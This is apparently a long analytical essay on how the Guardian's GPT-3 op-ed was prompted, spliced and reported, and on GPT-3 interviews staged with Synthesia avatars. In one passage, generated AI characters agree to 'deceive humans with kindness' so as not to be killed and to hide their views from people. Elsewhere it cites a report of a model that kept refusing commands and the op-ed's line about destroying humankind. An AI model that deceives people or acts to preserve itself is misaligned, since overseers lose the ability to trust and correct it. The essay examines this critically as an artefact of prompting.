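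Naming a word in order to ban it does not always backfire. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked one model 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious answer, such as asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The model used the banned word in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to give that word anyway, and in 44% when the word had been very likely. The ban usually lowered the word's probability, but raised it in 27% of the prompts where the model failed and 13% of those where it succeeded. Rana concluded that most failures happened because the ban was too weak, and that naming the word made it more likely only in a minority of cases.

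However, nobody told GPT-3 to avoid the subject of destruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, distinguish negation, which changes what a sentence claims, from suppression, which tries to keep a subject out of the text. They found that even under suppression, the forbidden concept remained easy to detect in a model's internal activity, much easier than when the prompt had not mentioned it. The Guardian's prompt used only negation, denying the threat but practically requiring GPT-3 to discuss it.

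The request already suggested a cheerful essay about safer roads and easier lives. Porr could have measured the effect of mentioning Hawking, the threat and the promise not to destroy anyone by running the request eight times without them and counting the drafts in which humanity came to harm.

### How good were the arguments?

Hinton and Wagemans examined what kinds of argument GPT-3 had produced and whether they were acceptable. They defined an argument as a conclusion with a premise offered to support it. They found a discernible argument in nine of the op-ed's 17 paragraphs. The others contained unsupported assertions, questions or text from the people who set the task. They published full evaluations of five arguments and judged one acceptable.

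Their method tests an argument with a series of questions. Some concern its role in the discussion, such as whether it is relevant and whether its conclusion adds anything to its premise. Others concern whether the premise is acceptable and supports the conclusion, or whether the wording is clear and consistent. An argument fails if the answer to any question is bad, unless the analyst can find a fair way to rephrase it.

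The argument that follows the blood and gore soon becomes circular. Humans "won't have to worry about fighting against me", the speaker says, "because they have nothing to fear". Having nothing to fear and not having to worry are practically the same thing, so a reader who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise for the same reason. The premise is also the conclusion that GPT-3 was supposed to defend, since the prompt had asked for an essay on why humans have "nothing to fear" from AI.

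Three other arguments failed for different reasons. The first was that AI needs attention because every other living thing does. But most living things do not need attention, and an AI lacks the emotional needs of those that want it. The second was that the op-ed contributes to the philosophical debate because an unnamed American reader found the speaker's writing entertaining. The third was an appeal for robot rights in which "we" seems to mean robots in one sentence and humans soon after. Hinton and Wagemans thought this confusion was the clearest sign among the mistakes that the author was not human, because people usually keep track of who they are when they argue.

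They also faulted the appeal for robot rights as irrelevant, saying GPT-3's task was to convince as many human beings as possible not to be afraid of it. They quoted that wording as an instruction to GPT-3, but it comes from the op-ed and is not in the prompt they printed. The mistake matters little, because the real request had the same aim.

They did accept the argument that the speaker is a servant of humans because it only does what humans program it to do. But they doubted that it would persuade anyone, because humans have good reason to fear other humans, and so also to fear those humans' servants. The op-ed already contained this objection in its line about destroying humankind, where the same premise, that humans program the AI, leads to the conclusion that humans should expect a disaster.

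Hinton and Wagemans probably did not evaluate the op-ed's prediction that AI will destroy humankind. They left out two passages that argued against the op-ed's main claim, and the prediction fits that description, although they do not identify the passages. They also left out two arguments that repeated others. They did not assess whether the piece holds together as a whole, which would have been unfair to GPT-3 after the editors had rearranged it. They treated each argument as GPT-3's own work because each was contained in its own paragraph. That is reasonable, but the editors had cut lines as well as paragraphs, and could have removed a premise from an argument.

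One in five is a poor estimate of GPT-3's success rate, because it is based on only five arguments from text that the editors had already chosen. They chose it for being thought-provoking, and thought-provoking text isn't necessarily sound. Hinton and Wagemans suspected that the proportion of relevant arguments in the original drafts was very low. They also didn't apply the same questions to human op-eds for comparison, and some columnists would probably do badly.

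### The dispute over disclosure

The criticism began on the day of publication. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) called the introduction fed to GPT-3 "highly prescriptive" and criticized the newspaper for publishing neither its edits nor the original drafts. Without them, readers could not judge whether GPT-3 or the editors deserved most of the credit. Mozilla fellow Daniel Leufer wrote on Twitter that the eight essays would have been interesting to see, but that splicing them together would misinform anyone who did not read the fine print.

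Charlie Beckett, who ran a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, was friendlier. He told Tobitt that the piece was a reasonable bit of journalism and a good example of text generation under human supervision, though it contained "more human than robot errors". He disliked the "tired cliché" of scary robots in the headline, since the subject was a piece of software. He also found it odd that the editors said only at the end that humans had written the prompts and edited the result, and he too would have liked to see the raw material.

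Fontanella-Khan defended both the splicing and the comparison with human writers. She was surprised by how much the drafts varied. The robot, as she called it, was cheeky in some places and earnest in others, and she wanted readers to see that range. She said that running a single draft would have been fine but would have lost everything in the others, and that running all eight would have been too much. Editors normally pull out the best and most interesting arguments from a writer's piece, she said, and she had done the same here. She thought the result was representative of the best GPT-3 could do.

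Her defence is better than some critics acknowledged. An editor who wants to show a range of voices has a good reason to combine drafts, and the note disclosed the number of drafts, most of the prompt and the kinds of changes the editors made. Sabeti had told readers that he picked the best responses for his op-ed, but he didn't say how many he rejected. In an article for the Australian university RMIT, a researcher who had used GPT-3's predecessor to write song lyrics said the editors' comparison with ordinary editing "sounds about right".

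But her reasons for splicing do not justify the headline. Readers told that a robot wrote the entire article will assume the robot also decided how to move from one point to the next, when the editors did that. Readers wondering whether to be scared would also need to see what GPT-3 usually produces, not only its best work. The newspaper could have put all eight drafts on a separate web page and linked to it, without filling the opinion page.

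The comparison with human writers is weak for another reason. Bailey, in *A Robot Didn't Write This Article*, doubted that editors normally receive eight versions of an op-ed and paste them together. TechTalks went further, saying that no publication had ever asked its writer for eight versions of an article, because editors who dislike a piece just reject it.

By later standards, the Guardian disclosed a lot. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran articles from American newspapers through an automated detector, which can make mistakes. Of 200 flagged articles they checked by hand, only seven disclosed any use of AI. In the opinion pages of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.5% of recent pieces, many of them by prominent guest contributors. Unlike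 the Guardian, which credited a machine with an op-ed that people had helped to write, those contributors published under their own names, though they may have had help from AI.

GPT-3 had no position to protect and was never given the finished piece, so only the editors could decide what its AI character believed. Human columnists can usually object to edits, and one who had written 500 words on why AI is safe would probably protest if an editor added a sentence from an abandoned draft saying that AI would destroy humankind.

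## How news reports turned the op-ed into a threat

Within three days of publication, the op-ed was one of the ten most-read pieces on the Guardian's website, according to Tobitt. It had been shared over 46,000 times by then and over 58,000 times by 14 September, and TechTalks guessed that it had hundreds of thousands of views. Some people shared it to complain about it, and the share count did not show how many sharers had reached the editors' note at the bottom. People who never opened the op-ed could still come across it in news reports, most of which quoted a few of its lines.

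The most alarming of those lines was "I know that I will not be able to avoid destroying humankind." In the op-ed, the speaker predicts that this will happen by accident and blames the humans who will program it. Most reporters did not quote the line, but one based a whole story on it.

### Eight news reports

Sky News Australia reported in its headline that the AI "blurts out" that it can't "avoid destroying humankind". The verb implied that GPT-3 had been hiding something. Sky did mention the assignment, saying in its first sentence that GPT-3 had "failed spectacularly" to convince people they had nothing to fear. It also printed the AI character's reason for the prediction, but only in the last quotation.

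Sky didn't mention that people had written an opening for GPT-3 and spliced the op-ed together from eight drafts. It reported that the AI "abruptly changed tack" 200 words into the piece, but a join between two drafts would look the same. It quoted "Artificial intelligence will not destroy humans" as the AI's own statement, although the sentence came from the prompt. It ended by mentioning that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned about AI. Readers could easily think that GPT-3 had independently confirmed Hawking's fear, when its prompt had quoted him.

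Fox News quoted from the same passage but stopped two sentences earlier, at the speaker's offer to "happily sacrifice my existence for the sake of humankind", so the robot seemed self-sacrificing rather than dangerous, as it had in Sky's report. Fox wrote in its first sentence that artificial intelligence had written the piece "entirely". Further down, it printed the prompt from the editors' note, and in its last paragraph it mentioned the eight drafts and the cuts. The promise that AI will not destroy humans therefore appears twice in the article, first as text fed to GPT-3 and then as something GPT-3 "wrote", but Fox did not comment on the repetition.

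The reassuring robot also appeared in the Washington Examiner's *'I have no desire to wipe out humans'*, which called the op-ed a 500-word essay. The Guardian had asked for 500 words, but the published piece was more than twice as long. The Examiner also said that the editors had edited "the draft", wrongly implying that there was only one. Writing a publishable essay of the right length in one attempt would have been much more impressive than what GPT-3 did.

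Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI* made fun of the piece, calling it one of the least convincing op-eds the Junkee writer had read in a while. The headline ended "And We're Terrified", and the picture was credited to "iRobot", presumably the film *I, Robot*, in which robots turn on people. Junkee, too, began by saying that an AI had written the entire op-ed. About halfway down, it explained that GPT-3 had been given a few opening lines and had produced eight versions, which an editor had combined. Junkee partly attributed the choppy flow to this process.

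Junkee also collected reactions from Twitter. The computer scientist Laura Nolan called it irresponsible to print such a piece without making clear that it was text generation and not cognition. Another user wrote that the robot "CLEARLY wants to kill us all" and quoted a passage from the piece. Apart from its first few words, people had written that passage for the prompt, including Hawking's warning and the promise not to destroy humans.

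The Telegraph, a newspaper in Kolkata, published an editorial about the op-ed on 20 September, *Writing on the screen* (2020). It called the op-ed "chilling" but took it to mean that humans, not machines, would bring about Armageddon, which was almost the opposite of Sky's reading. The editorial mentioned the assignment and the eight combined pieces in its first paragraph. It then presented a quotation containing an ellipsis as GPT-3's "cold fact". The quotation starts with the promise that AI will not destroy humans, which came from the prompt, and continues after the ellipsis with the line telling humans to keep hating and fighting each other.

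The board knew the objection that GPT-3 did not understand its own words, but replied that this made the essay even grimmer, because a model that only stitches together what people have written must have got the violence from us. One op-ed is poor evidence for that claim, even if it is reasonable about human writing in general. The prompt had made human extinction the subject, and the op-ed's editors had picked the passages they found most thought-provoking. The board also imagined that GPT-3 might have learned from conversations overheard by Alexa or Siri, but the model was trained on web pages and books.

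Other outlets put the editing near the top. Robitzki, at the technology site Futurism, credited GPT-3 with the op-ed in his headline but said in the line below that human editors had played a major role. He described the eight drafts and the splicing in his second section, but never described the prompt. InsideHook, a lifestyle site, said that AI had written "most of" the essay and that a real person had supplied the introduction. The Next Web quoted the request and much of the opening before it turned to the eight drafts. It also quoted the science writer Martin Robbins, who compared the exercise to pasting together lines from spam emails and "claiming the spammers composed Hamlet".

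| Report | "Destroying humankind" line | Prompt | Eight drafts, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky News Australia | Headline, first sentence and near the end | Request only, first sentence | Not mentioned |
| Fox News | Not quoted | Request and opening, upper half | Last paragraph |
| Washington Examiner | Not quoted | Request only, near the top | Not mentioned |
| Junkee | Not quoted | Request at the top, opening mentioned midway | Midway |
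| *Writing on the screen* | Not quoted | Request only, first paragraph | First paragraph |
| Robitzki | Not quoted | Not described | Second section |
| InsideHook | Not quoted | Request and opening, near the top | Near the top |
| The Next Web | Not quoted | Request and part of the opening, near the top | Near the top |

Six of the eight reports mentioned the drafts. Only one report quoted the famous line, and it was one of the two that did not mention them. Eight reports are too few to represent the whole press, but they do not suggest that journalists generally hid the editing.

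The headlines were more misleading than the articles. None of the headlines at Futurism, Junkee or the Examiner mentioned that people had edited the op-ed. Dale had noticed the same gap in earlier coverage of GPT-3. In July, a New York Times headline said machines were getting "terrifyingly good" at writing, and in August the Telegraph in London told readers to be "very worried" about AI-generated text. Dale found that the articles under such headlines were generally less sensational and usually described GPT-3's limitations quite well. Exceptions among the headlines on the op-ed included The Next Web's, which was openly critical, and *Guardian touts op-ed on why AI takeover won’t happen*, which added that "tech-heads smell a human behind the trick".

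### Entry 85 in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI, used Sky's headline as the title of *Incident 85*. The entry's description says that the op-ed "included threats to destroy humankind", although the speaker had predicted an accident and Sky had presented that prediction as a slip of the tongue. Sky's article was the only news report attached to the entry.

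A test copy of the AI Incident Database site has a fuller description of the case, which mentions the request and says that human editors spliced eight responses together. Whoever classified the case therefore knew more than the short description suggests. The test copy rates the severity as "Negligible" and classifies the harm as "Psychological harm". The live page records no deaths, injuries or identifiable victim, and lists the party allegedly harmed by OpenAI's system as "Unknown".

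The live page also classifies the problem as "Specification", meaning that the system did not behave as its designer or operator really intended. That may be true of the draft that contained the line, since the Guardian had asked for a reassuring op-ed, but it is a strange description of the published version, because the editors chose to keep the line.

The entry lost its status as an incident in 2022. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defined an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system is implicated. It added a lower category, the issue, for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The AI Incident Database (2022) then listed six entries that its editors had converted to issues. The editors removed one, about Christmas carols written by a neural network, because the project "was designed to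 be humorous and is in fact humorous". Another concerned a company's test of GPT-3 for medical work. No real patient had used the chatbot, but the test had led to headlines about it telling a fake patient to commit suicide.

The reason given for reclassifying entry 85 was "Unclear who was harmed, if anyone". That is sensible, although the new category does not fit well either. The only serious harm in the story is the hypothetical destruction of humankind.

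According to a harsher note beside the entry, human editors had "manipulated" GPT-3 "to exaggerate harm". This goes beyond the evidence. Amana Fontanella-Khan, who edited the op-ed, said she wanted to show the range of the drafts. Without the drafts, nobody outside the project can tell whether her selection made the text more or less menacing. The database entry was also exaggerated, and its description still contained the word "threats" after the downgrade.

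McGregor and colleagues wrote that most of the incident reports in the database came from popular press coverage of AI misbehaviour. The database can therefore miss whatever reporters leave out, especially when an entry relies on one article. In a blog post about the new definitions, they explained that the decision usually depends on whether somebody alleges that a case meets the criteria. Nobody quoted in Sky's article alleged that the op-ed had harmed anyone.

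### What the fact check corrected

On 1 October the fact-checking company Logically published an article by Veena S (2020) on the claim that GPT-3 had written the op-ed entirely by itself. She pointed to the prompt, the eight outputs and the editing, and concluded that nobody could be sure who was mainly responsible for the op-ed.

All of that was right, but The Next Web had published it 23 days earlier, on the day the op-ed appeared. The fact check follows that article closely and even shares phrases with it, such as "vaunted language generator". It calls Robbins an AI researcher, while The Next Web had called him a science researcher and writer.

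The fact check covered only authorship. It did not mention the line about destroying humankind or address whether the op-ed contained a threat. Someone who had read only Sky's report would have learned that people helped write the piece, but not that they wrote its opening promise or that the alarming line was a prediction about human error.

### Has anyone counted the coverage?

No study seems to have counted news reports about GPT-3 or the op-ed, or measured how many mentioned the editing. The closest studies covered broader topics or different periods. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 24,827 English-language articles about language models from January 2018 to November 2023, and rated 66% as neutral in tone and 28% as positive. But their week-by-week analysis starts with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, two years after the op-ed.

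*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) used software to score the emotional tone of 14,752 American articles that used the phrase "artificial intelligence". Tone declined in the 30 days after OpenAI presented GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, and no such significant change in direction followed the releases of GPT-1 or ChatGPT. Frightening stories about GPT-3 are a poor explanation for the decline, because the 30 days ended more than two months before the op-ed and Paluch excluded opinion pieces. During the same weeks, people protested over the murder of George Floyd, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on selling facial recognition to the police.

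Two other studies covered September 2020 but did not examine GPT-3 separately. Moran and Shaikh (2022), in *Robots in the News and Newsrooms*, analysed 95 articles from 2016 to 2020 about the use of AI in journalism. In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit reported on AI coverage in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023. They disputed the common charge that journalists systematically hyped AI, but criticised journalists for presenting it as inevitable.

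### The case for the coverage

The op-ed and the reports about it did get the public talking about how text generators work, which a technical paper would have led few people to do. Charlie Beckett, who disliked the Guardian's headline, told Tobitt that the piece had "helped create an interesting debate" among the newspaper's commenters about its tone and style. RMIT University used the op-ed as an occasion to explain language models, from simple word counts to GPT-3. *Murderbot, is that you?* (2020), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, included both the line about destroying humankind and a reader's explanation that GPT-3 sounded like a science fiction character because it had learned from science fiction.

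Dale, who otherwise criticized the Guardian harshly, called the op-ed a "playful experiment" and wrote that there was never any suggestion that readers should take GPT-3's output seriously. The newspaper may have intended it that way, but some readers took it seriously. The Kolkata editorial board drew lessons from the op-ed for India's citizens, even though it had told its own readers about the eight drafts.

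Fontanella-Khan also credited GPT-3 with insight, even though she knew about the process. She described GPT-3 well when she told Tobitt that it was "refracting back" the many ways people write online. But in the same interview she called it "very perceptive" for remarking that it was not used to being read outside its bubble. The Kolkata editorial also admired GPT-3 for being glad to have left its bubble, although GPT-3 had no regular readers and no bubble to leave.

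## Video interviews with a synthetic face

Unlike the Guardian, which gave its robot only a byline, other people gave GPT-3's AI character a face and a voice by having an avatar, a synthetic video presenter, speak its lines. Several of them used Synthesia, a London company whose customers type a script and download a video of a lifelike person reading it. GPT-3 wrote each reply in full before the avatar spoke it, although the videos look like live conversations.

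### From the text box to the screen

The maker first interviews GPT-3's AI character in text. She copies each reply into Synthesia's web page, chooses a face and a voice, and exports a clip of the avatar speaking the words. If she wants to appear as the interviewer, she films herself asking the questions. She then places each answer after its question in a video editor, with a pause in between.

The face comes from a real person, often an actor or one of Synthesia's employees. In the recording session that Thompson (2022) describes in *Synthesia*, the actor stands in front of a green screen and reads a script of about 265 words. The script is a pep talk about positive thinking, with marked places to pause and close the lips. The session should take about five minutes. Synthesia's software turns the footage into a "programmable head", which can speak whatever a customer types unless the company's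 filters block it. The voice is synthetic and is not the actor's. In January 2022 customers could choose from about 80 languages and styles.

An avatar that seems to be contemplating the end of humanity may therefore have the expression of someone who was recommending optimism. A GZERO Media journalist (2024) who had an avatar made of himself called it a "digital puppet" and described his typing as ventriloquism.

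Thompson says he pasted GPT-3's replies verbatim into Synthesia for his avatar, Leta. In the description of *No, this angry AI isn't fake (see comment), w Elon Musk* (2022), another video with Synthesia avatars, the makers also say they never change the AI's words. Even with its words unchanged, GPT-3 supplied only a small part of what viewers saw and heard.

| What the viewer sees or hears | Where it came from |
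|---|---|
| The AI character's words | GPT-3, continuing the maker's prompt |
| The face | A filmed person, whom the maker usually picked from a menu |
| The voice and accent | Speech software, in a style the maker picked |
| Glances, blinks and head movements | The avatar software and the actor's footage |
| Pauses within a reply | The speech software |
| Pauses between speakers | The maker, in the video editor |
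| The title | The maker |

The avatar's movements are the easiest part of these videos to misread. In TED's *How AI digital doppelgängers could change the way we communicate* (2024), Synthesia's chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, said that most avatar products, though not his own company's, looped real footage of a person and changed only the lips. He said the illusion worked in short bursts, but after a while viewers noticed that the head and hands did not match the words. If Synthesia's avatars of 2021 had the same weakness, an eyebrow raised during a threat had nothing to do with the threat. Riparbelli also said that the following year Synthesia would launch an avatar people could talk to in real time, so the company's avatars could not have been conversing live in 2021.

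The avatars also could not appear to listen. In *Avatarized myself*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user presented a dialogue made with GPT-3, Synthesia and the editing program Descript. One viewer asked for a "default listening mode", so that each avatar would seem to pay attention while the other spoke. The user had wanted the same thing while editing, but Synthesia did not offer it. Another viewer thought the neutral faces and tone made the speakers seem robotic. That could change how a line comes across, because GPT-3's better insults, such as the ones in Sabeti's op-ed, are dry jokes that can sound like plain contempt in a flat voice.

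The same maker had left GPT-3's text unedited, partly to keep an "AI aesthetic" and partly because it did not seem to need editing. GPT-3 sometimes changed the subject or answered illogically, but so skilfully that the maker thought "you can hardly tell". Such lapses are even harder to notice in a video, because the viewer can't look back at the question as a reader can, and the next line arrives before there is time to compare the answer with it.

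Synthesia was the most convenient way to add a synthetic voice and face, but there were others. For a video called *Two Poets*, Olli Kesseli combined poems from GPT-3 with a voice from Amazon's speech service and a separate model that matched lip movements to the sound.

### Eric Elliott's interview

Eric Elliott, a software developer who writes about and teaches JavaScript programming, made a video called "What It's Like To be a Computer: An Interview with GPT-3". The Lifeboat Foundation reposted his description of the video in *What It's Like To be a Computer*. In the description, he links to OpenAI's announcement of the API and to the paper that introduced GPT-3, and credits Synthesia with the avatar. The rest of the description is about his books, courses and career. It omits the prompt, the settings and the number of completions he generated.

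The video must have been made after 11 June 2020, when OpenAI announced the API, and no later than 20 December 2022, when an anonymous blogger linked to it in *What It's Like To be a Computer* (2022). No reliable view count seems to be available. There also seems to be no transcript or prompt in circulation, so the video's lines are untraced and there is no basis for saying whether the AI character belittled people, threatened them or was polite.

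In *SudoLang* (2023), Elliott wrote that he had been giving language models instructions in pseudocode, an informal sketch of a computer program, since mid-2020, and that he had thrown away most of GPT-3's completions. That was a different task from an interview, so his account is not evidence that he discarded any of the AI character's answers.

The video's title resembles that of "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", a famous 1974 essay in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. The video's title refers to what it is like to be a computer, which assumes that there is something it is like to be one. GPT-3 could supply a description whether or not that was true, just as it named a dog as its favourite animal when Kevin Lacker asked.

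The blogger who shared the video was impressed and wrote that computers had almost reached the point of passing the Turing test. But the blogger also gave a fair summary of the problem, which was that the AI "appears to understand more than it actually does" because it had studied human conversation in order to imitate it.

### Hal and Sophia

In Jack Soslow's video "Two AIs talk about becoming human", two avatars talk to each other without a human interviewer. Lifeboat Foundation's *Two AIs talk about becoming human. (GPT-3)* reposts his description, which includes the whole three-line prompt. The first line introduces a conversation between two AIs, both "clever, humorous, and intelligent". In the other two, Hal wishes Sophia good evening, and Sophia says it is great to see Hal again.

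GPT-3 wrote everything after that. Soslow says this was the first conversation he generated and that he did not edit the text. He made separate Synthesia clips for the two speakers and spliced them "so that it looks like a real conversation".

Soslow's disclosure is better than the Guardian's in one respect. Readers of the op-ed learned that there were eight drafts but never saw them, while Soslow says that the conversation in his video was the first he generated. That makes it less likely that he picked the most dramatic of several. He could still have been selective, because he does not say whether he generated others afterwards or, if the conversation took more than one completion, whether he kept every continuation. He also decided to make the video after reading the text, and he might not have made it if the conversation had been mundane.

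The larger problem is that a single model wrote both characters. Soslow says that he "built" the two AIs using GPT-3, but he did this by typing three lines. He wasn't playing a part himself, so he didn't need a stop sequence to keep GPT-3 from writing his lines, and it could write both parts. When Hal asked something, GPT-3 made up both the question and Sophia's answer, with the whole conversation as context. If the two agreed about the sadness of being a machine, their agreement was consistency within a single text. Giving Hal and Sophia separate faces made it very hard to notice that one model was writing both.

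Soslow says that the AIs discuss existential dread and love, and "even somewhat assume gender roles". He calls these three big issues for sentient AI, and adds that we are going through the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. The prompt is a likely source of at least two of the themes, love and gender roles. Hal is a man's name and Sophia is a woman's. They meet in the evening, they have met before, and one of them is delighted about it. Many stories that begin this way become love stories, and in many of those the man and the woman follow conventional gender roles.

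GPT-3 had no gender of its own. For *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health*, researchers asked the model what it thought of gender research and which sex and gender it identified with, and its answer was male and cisgender. When they then asked only the second question, the answer was "female and gender-fluid". They used a temperature of 0.7, so the difference may have come from the wording or from chance. In answer to another question, GPT-3 gave its name as John Doe and said it was trained on a Google model.

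The names also have a history. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills all but one of the crew. It greets the survivor, Dave Bowman, with "Good evening, Dave" in one scene. Walter (2022), in *A Case Report On The "A.I. Locked-In Problem"*, treats the film as a landmark in popular ideas about computers. He wrongly dates it to the early 1970s and says the machine kills everybody on board, which gives some idea of HAL's reputation. Sophia is a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics that Saudi Arabia declared a citizen in 2017, amid wide publicity. The web pages in GPT-3's training data dated from 2016 to 2019, so they very probably included text about both.

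Soslow does not list murder among the themes, even though Hal shares a name with one of the most notorious killers in science fiction. The character apparently talked about love. The name may have mattered less than the adjectives and the friendly greeting, or it may have suggested only a machine that thinks about its own existence. One conversation is not enough to tell which. Somebody could have tested this by running the same three lines many times with Hal and Sophia, and then with two names that no famous machine has had.

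The names stayed in the text, and GPT-3 kept drawing on them. Walter found that a later version of the model could get stuck in a story. In one kind of conversation, it played a game of refusing commands and usually kept playing when told to stop. His three examples were chosen from many conversations, so they show that this could happen but not how often it did. He considers it one of the most serious problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That seems too strong, since a user could end the chat by clearing the text box.

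### Bots that "know they are bots"

Soslow's video inspired an imitation, *Two AIs Have An Existential Crisis (GPT-3)*, whose maker credits him. Its prompt has three sentences and no opening lines of dialogue. It introduces a conversation between two AIs, describes both as "humorous, intelligent, and kind", and ends with "They know they are bots." GPT-3 generated the dialogue, and the maker used Synthesia to turn it into a video.

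The maker was "both amazed and horrified by the level of self-awareness" in the result, but the last sentence of the prompt had already described the bots as self-aware. It would have been more surprising if they had not known what they were, since a fictional character introduced as knowing a secret about himself usually talks about it. The existential crisis in the title also follows fairly naturally, because characters in fiction who learn that they are artificial seldom take it calmly.

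This description is also less clear than Soslow's about the editing. Its account of the scripts as "generated, uploaded to synthesia.io, and edited" could refer to editing the words or the video. It doesn't include the number of conversations the maker generated.

It ends with an apology for having had to delete the bots. This may be a joke, but it fits the video's premise that they were two beings. The maker could have deleted only a transcript and some video clips. GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's computers, and anyone with access could type the three sentences again and get two more bots with no memory of the first pair.

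### Two models and a human messenger

Alberto Romero arranged a conversation that did involve two models for *What Does an AI Say to Another?*, published in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. He opened the playgrounds for GPT-3 and J1-Jumbo, a model of similar size from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and copied each model's reply into the other. He added no faces or voices.

Romero's prompt introduced "two powerful AIs" that were witty, friendly and very knowledgeable about human nature, and were exchanging thoughts and feelings about humans "through storytelling". He also wrote some sample lines to steer the models toward his preferred topic. He marked the whole prompt in bold, but plain-text copies lose the formatting and so don't show which lines he wrote. The most insulting remark in the piece, that humans may be "too dumb to recognize the risk" of building something smarter than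 themselves, is the fourth line of the dialogue, so Romero may well have written it.

A more sinister passage comes after his first comment on the models' output. GPT-3's character decides to be as nice as possible to humans. J1-Jumbo's character warns that humans will manipulate it, and asks what it will do if they decide to kill it. GPT-3's character says it will not let that happen and, when asked how, suggests "deceiving them with kindness". J1-Jumbo's character calls this a good plan. The two soon agree not to tell humans that humans are not wise enough to handle them.

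No one typed a request for deceit, but J1-Jumbo's questions worked much like a leading interviewer's. Its character first introduced a threat to the AI's life, then demanded a way to stop it. "Deceiving them with kindness" answered the question while keeping the character friendly, as the prompt required. The two characters then said that they should help humans avoid destruction and went on to discuss Sophocles, with GPT-3's character saying it had read only one of his plays.

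Romero's comments are unusually frank about the role of chance. When GPT-3's character chose to be nice, he wrote that he could easily have got "as mean as possible" by redoing the generation a few times. He does not report trying this, but he was right that a single generation could change the conversation's direction. He also opened with a disclaimer that language models have no thoughts, feelings or intent, and pointed out that the deception line would show manipulative intent only "if GPT-3 were human".

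Romero was less convincing when he explained why GPT-3's character suddenly asked about human stories. He wrote that nothing earlier had hinted at the question and attributed it to the high temperature. But his own prompt had said that the AIs were talking "through storytelling", so the temperature may have affected only when the subject came up. He also concluded that he had removed the human from the exchange, although he had chosen the speakers' personalities, their topic and their opening lines.

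Romero said an earlier version of the conversation "didn't get much traction". The lack of faces may explain this, since his text contains a plot to deceive humanity and Soslow's themes sound milder, but the two pieces also differed in their words, publishers and audiences.

### Faces, voices and belief in a mind

Text can persuade somebody that there is a mind behind it, even without a face. In the best-known case, Google engineer Blake Lemoine decided in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient after talking to it by typing. Google eventually fired him, as The New York Times' *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* (2022) reported. Henry Shevlin had felt an urge to comfort GPT-3's frightened Pratchett, which was also only text.

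A body may still help an AI seem aware. The same article describes how Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, temporarily believed that the robot Desdemona "was sensing what we were feeling and doing" when it performed with his band. He believed this despite having worked on AI for decades and knowing how such systems are built. His experience is only an anecdote, though, and playing music with a robot is very different from watching an interview on YouTube.

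Riparbelli thinks that faces and voices will make a great difference. In the TED interview he said that people already say "please" to ChatGPT although they know it is a program, and that they will think of an avatar as more human once they can talk to it. He may be right, but he has a financial interest in the claim because he sells avatars. He also said, without giving figures, that in a study Synthesia did with University College London, people finished videos with avatars faster than videos with human presenters because they went back less often to rewatch passages. The study was about learning from video, and how quickly viewers finish one isn't evidence of whether they believe the presenter has a mind.

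In research on police-style interviews, a human answers the questions instead. *Look into my eyes* found that adult eyewitnesses used a lower threshold for reporting what they remembered when the interviewer was an avatar without a face. A face can therefore affect how people behave in a conversation, but the face in this study was not presented as that of a thinking machine.

A direct test would present one GPT-3 reply to three groups, as text, a voice recording or an avatar, and ask each group how much the speaker understood, felt or intended. Kesseli suggested an informal version to viewers of *Two Poets*, asking what feelings the poems aroused when they read them without the video. Kesseli thought that the visuals were the uncanny part for most people.

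Later avatar interviews have tended to imitate real people, so viewers can check the avatar's answers against what the person has said. They couldn't do this with Hal and Sophia, who had no opinions outside the transcript. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, interviewed a double of himself that drew on two decades of his books, articles and speeches. Popular Science's *Watch a tech billionaire talk to his AI-generated clone* noted that the double picked its nose. For a documentary about Elon Musk, who had declined to take part, the director Alex Gibney used an avatar whose answers drew on Musk's public statements, according to gen-ai.news' *Alex Gibney on How a CGI Avatar Helped Simulate the Elon Musk* (2026).

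## Leta, and the "angry AI" video that followed

Leta, a GPT-3 character with a Synthesia face and an Australian accent, appeared in 68 YouTube episodes of conversations, whereas Hal and Sophia had only one conversation. Its maker, Alan D. Thompson, was an Australian consultant who had worked with the families of child prodigies. He named it after Leta Hollingworth, a professor of gifted education. In *The GPT-3 Leta video series*, Thompson dates the first conversation to 8 April 2021 and puts the series' views at more than five million.

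Thompson held each conversation in text, turned the replies into avatar clips, then filmed himself asking the same questions in a single take. He describes his reactions on camera as genuine because he was seeing and hearing the avatar for the first time. But he had already read the replies, since he had typed his next question in response to each one.

When OpenAI retired the model in July 2023, Thompson announced that Leta had "passed away" and invited condolences. On the same page he lists Leta's likes as "Nothing, it is an AI!" and says people should think of GPT-3 only as a very good text predictor, with no thought or awareness between prompts.

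### Two prompts, one of them secret

For the first 36 episodes, Thompson used Emerson, a chatbot that the company Quickchat had built on GPT-3. Quickchat kept Emerson's prompt private, and Thompson did not know what was in it. A line from the prompt that allegedly leaked in October 2021 described the chatbot as "always very polite" and "very intelligent", with answers that were often funny.

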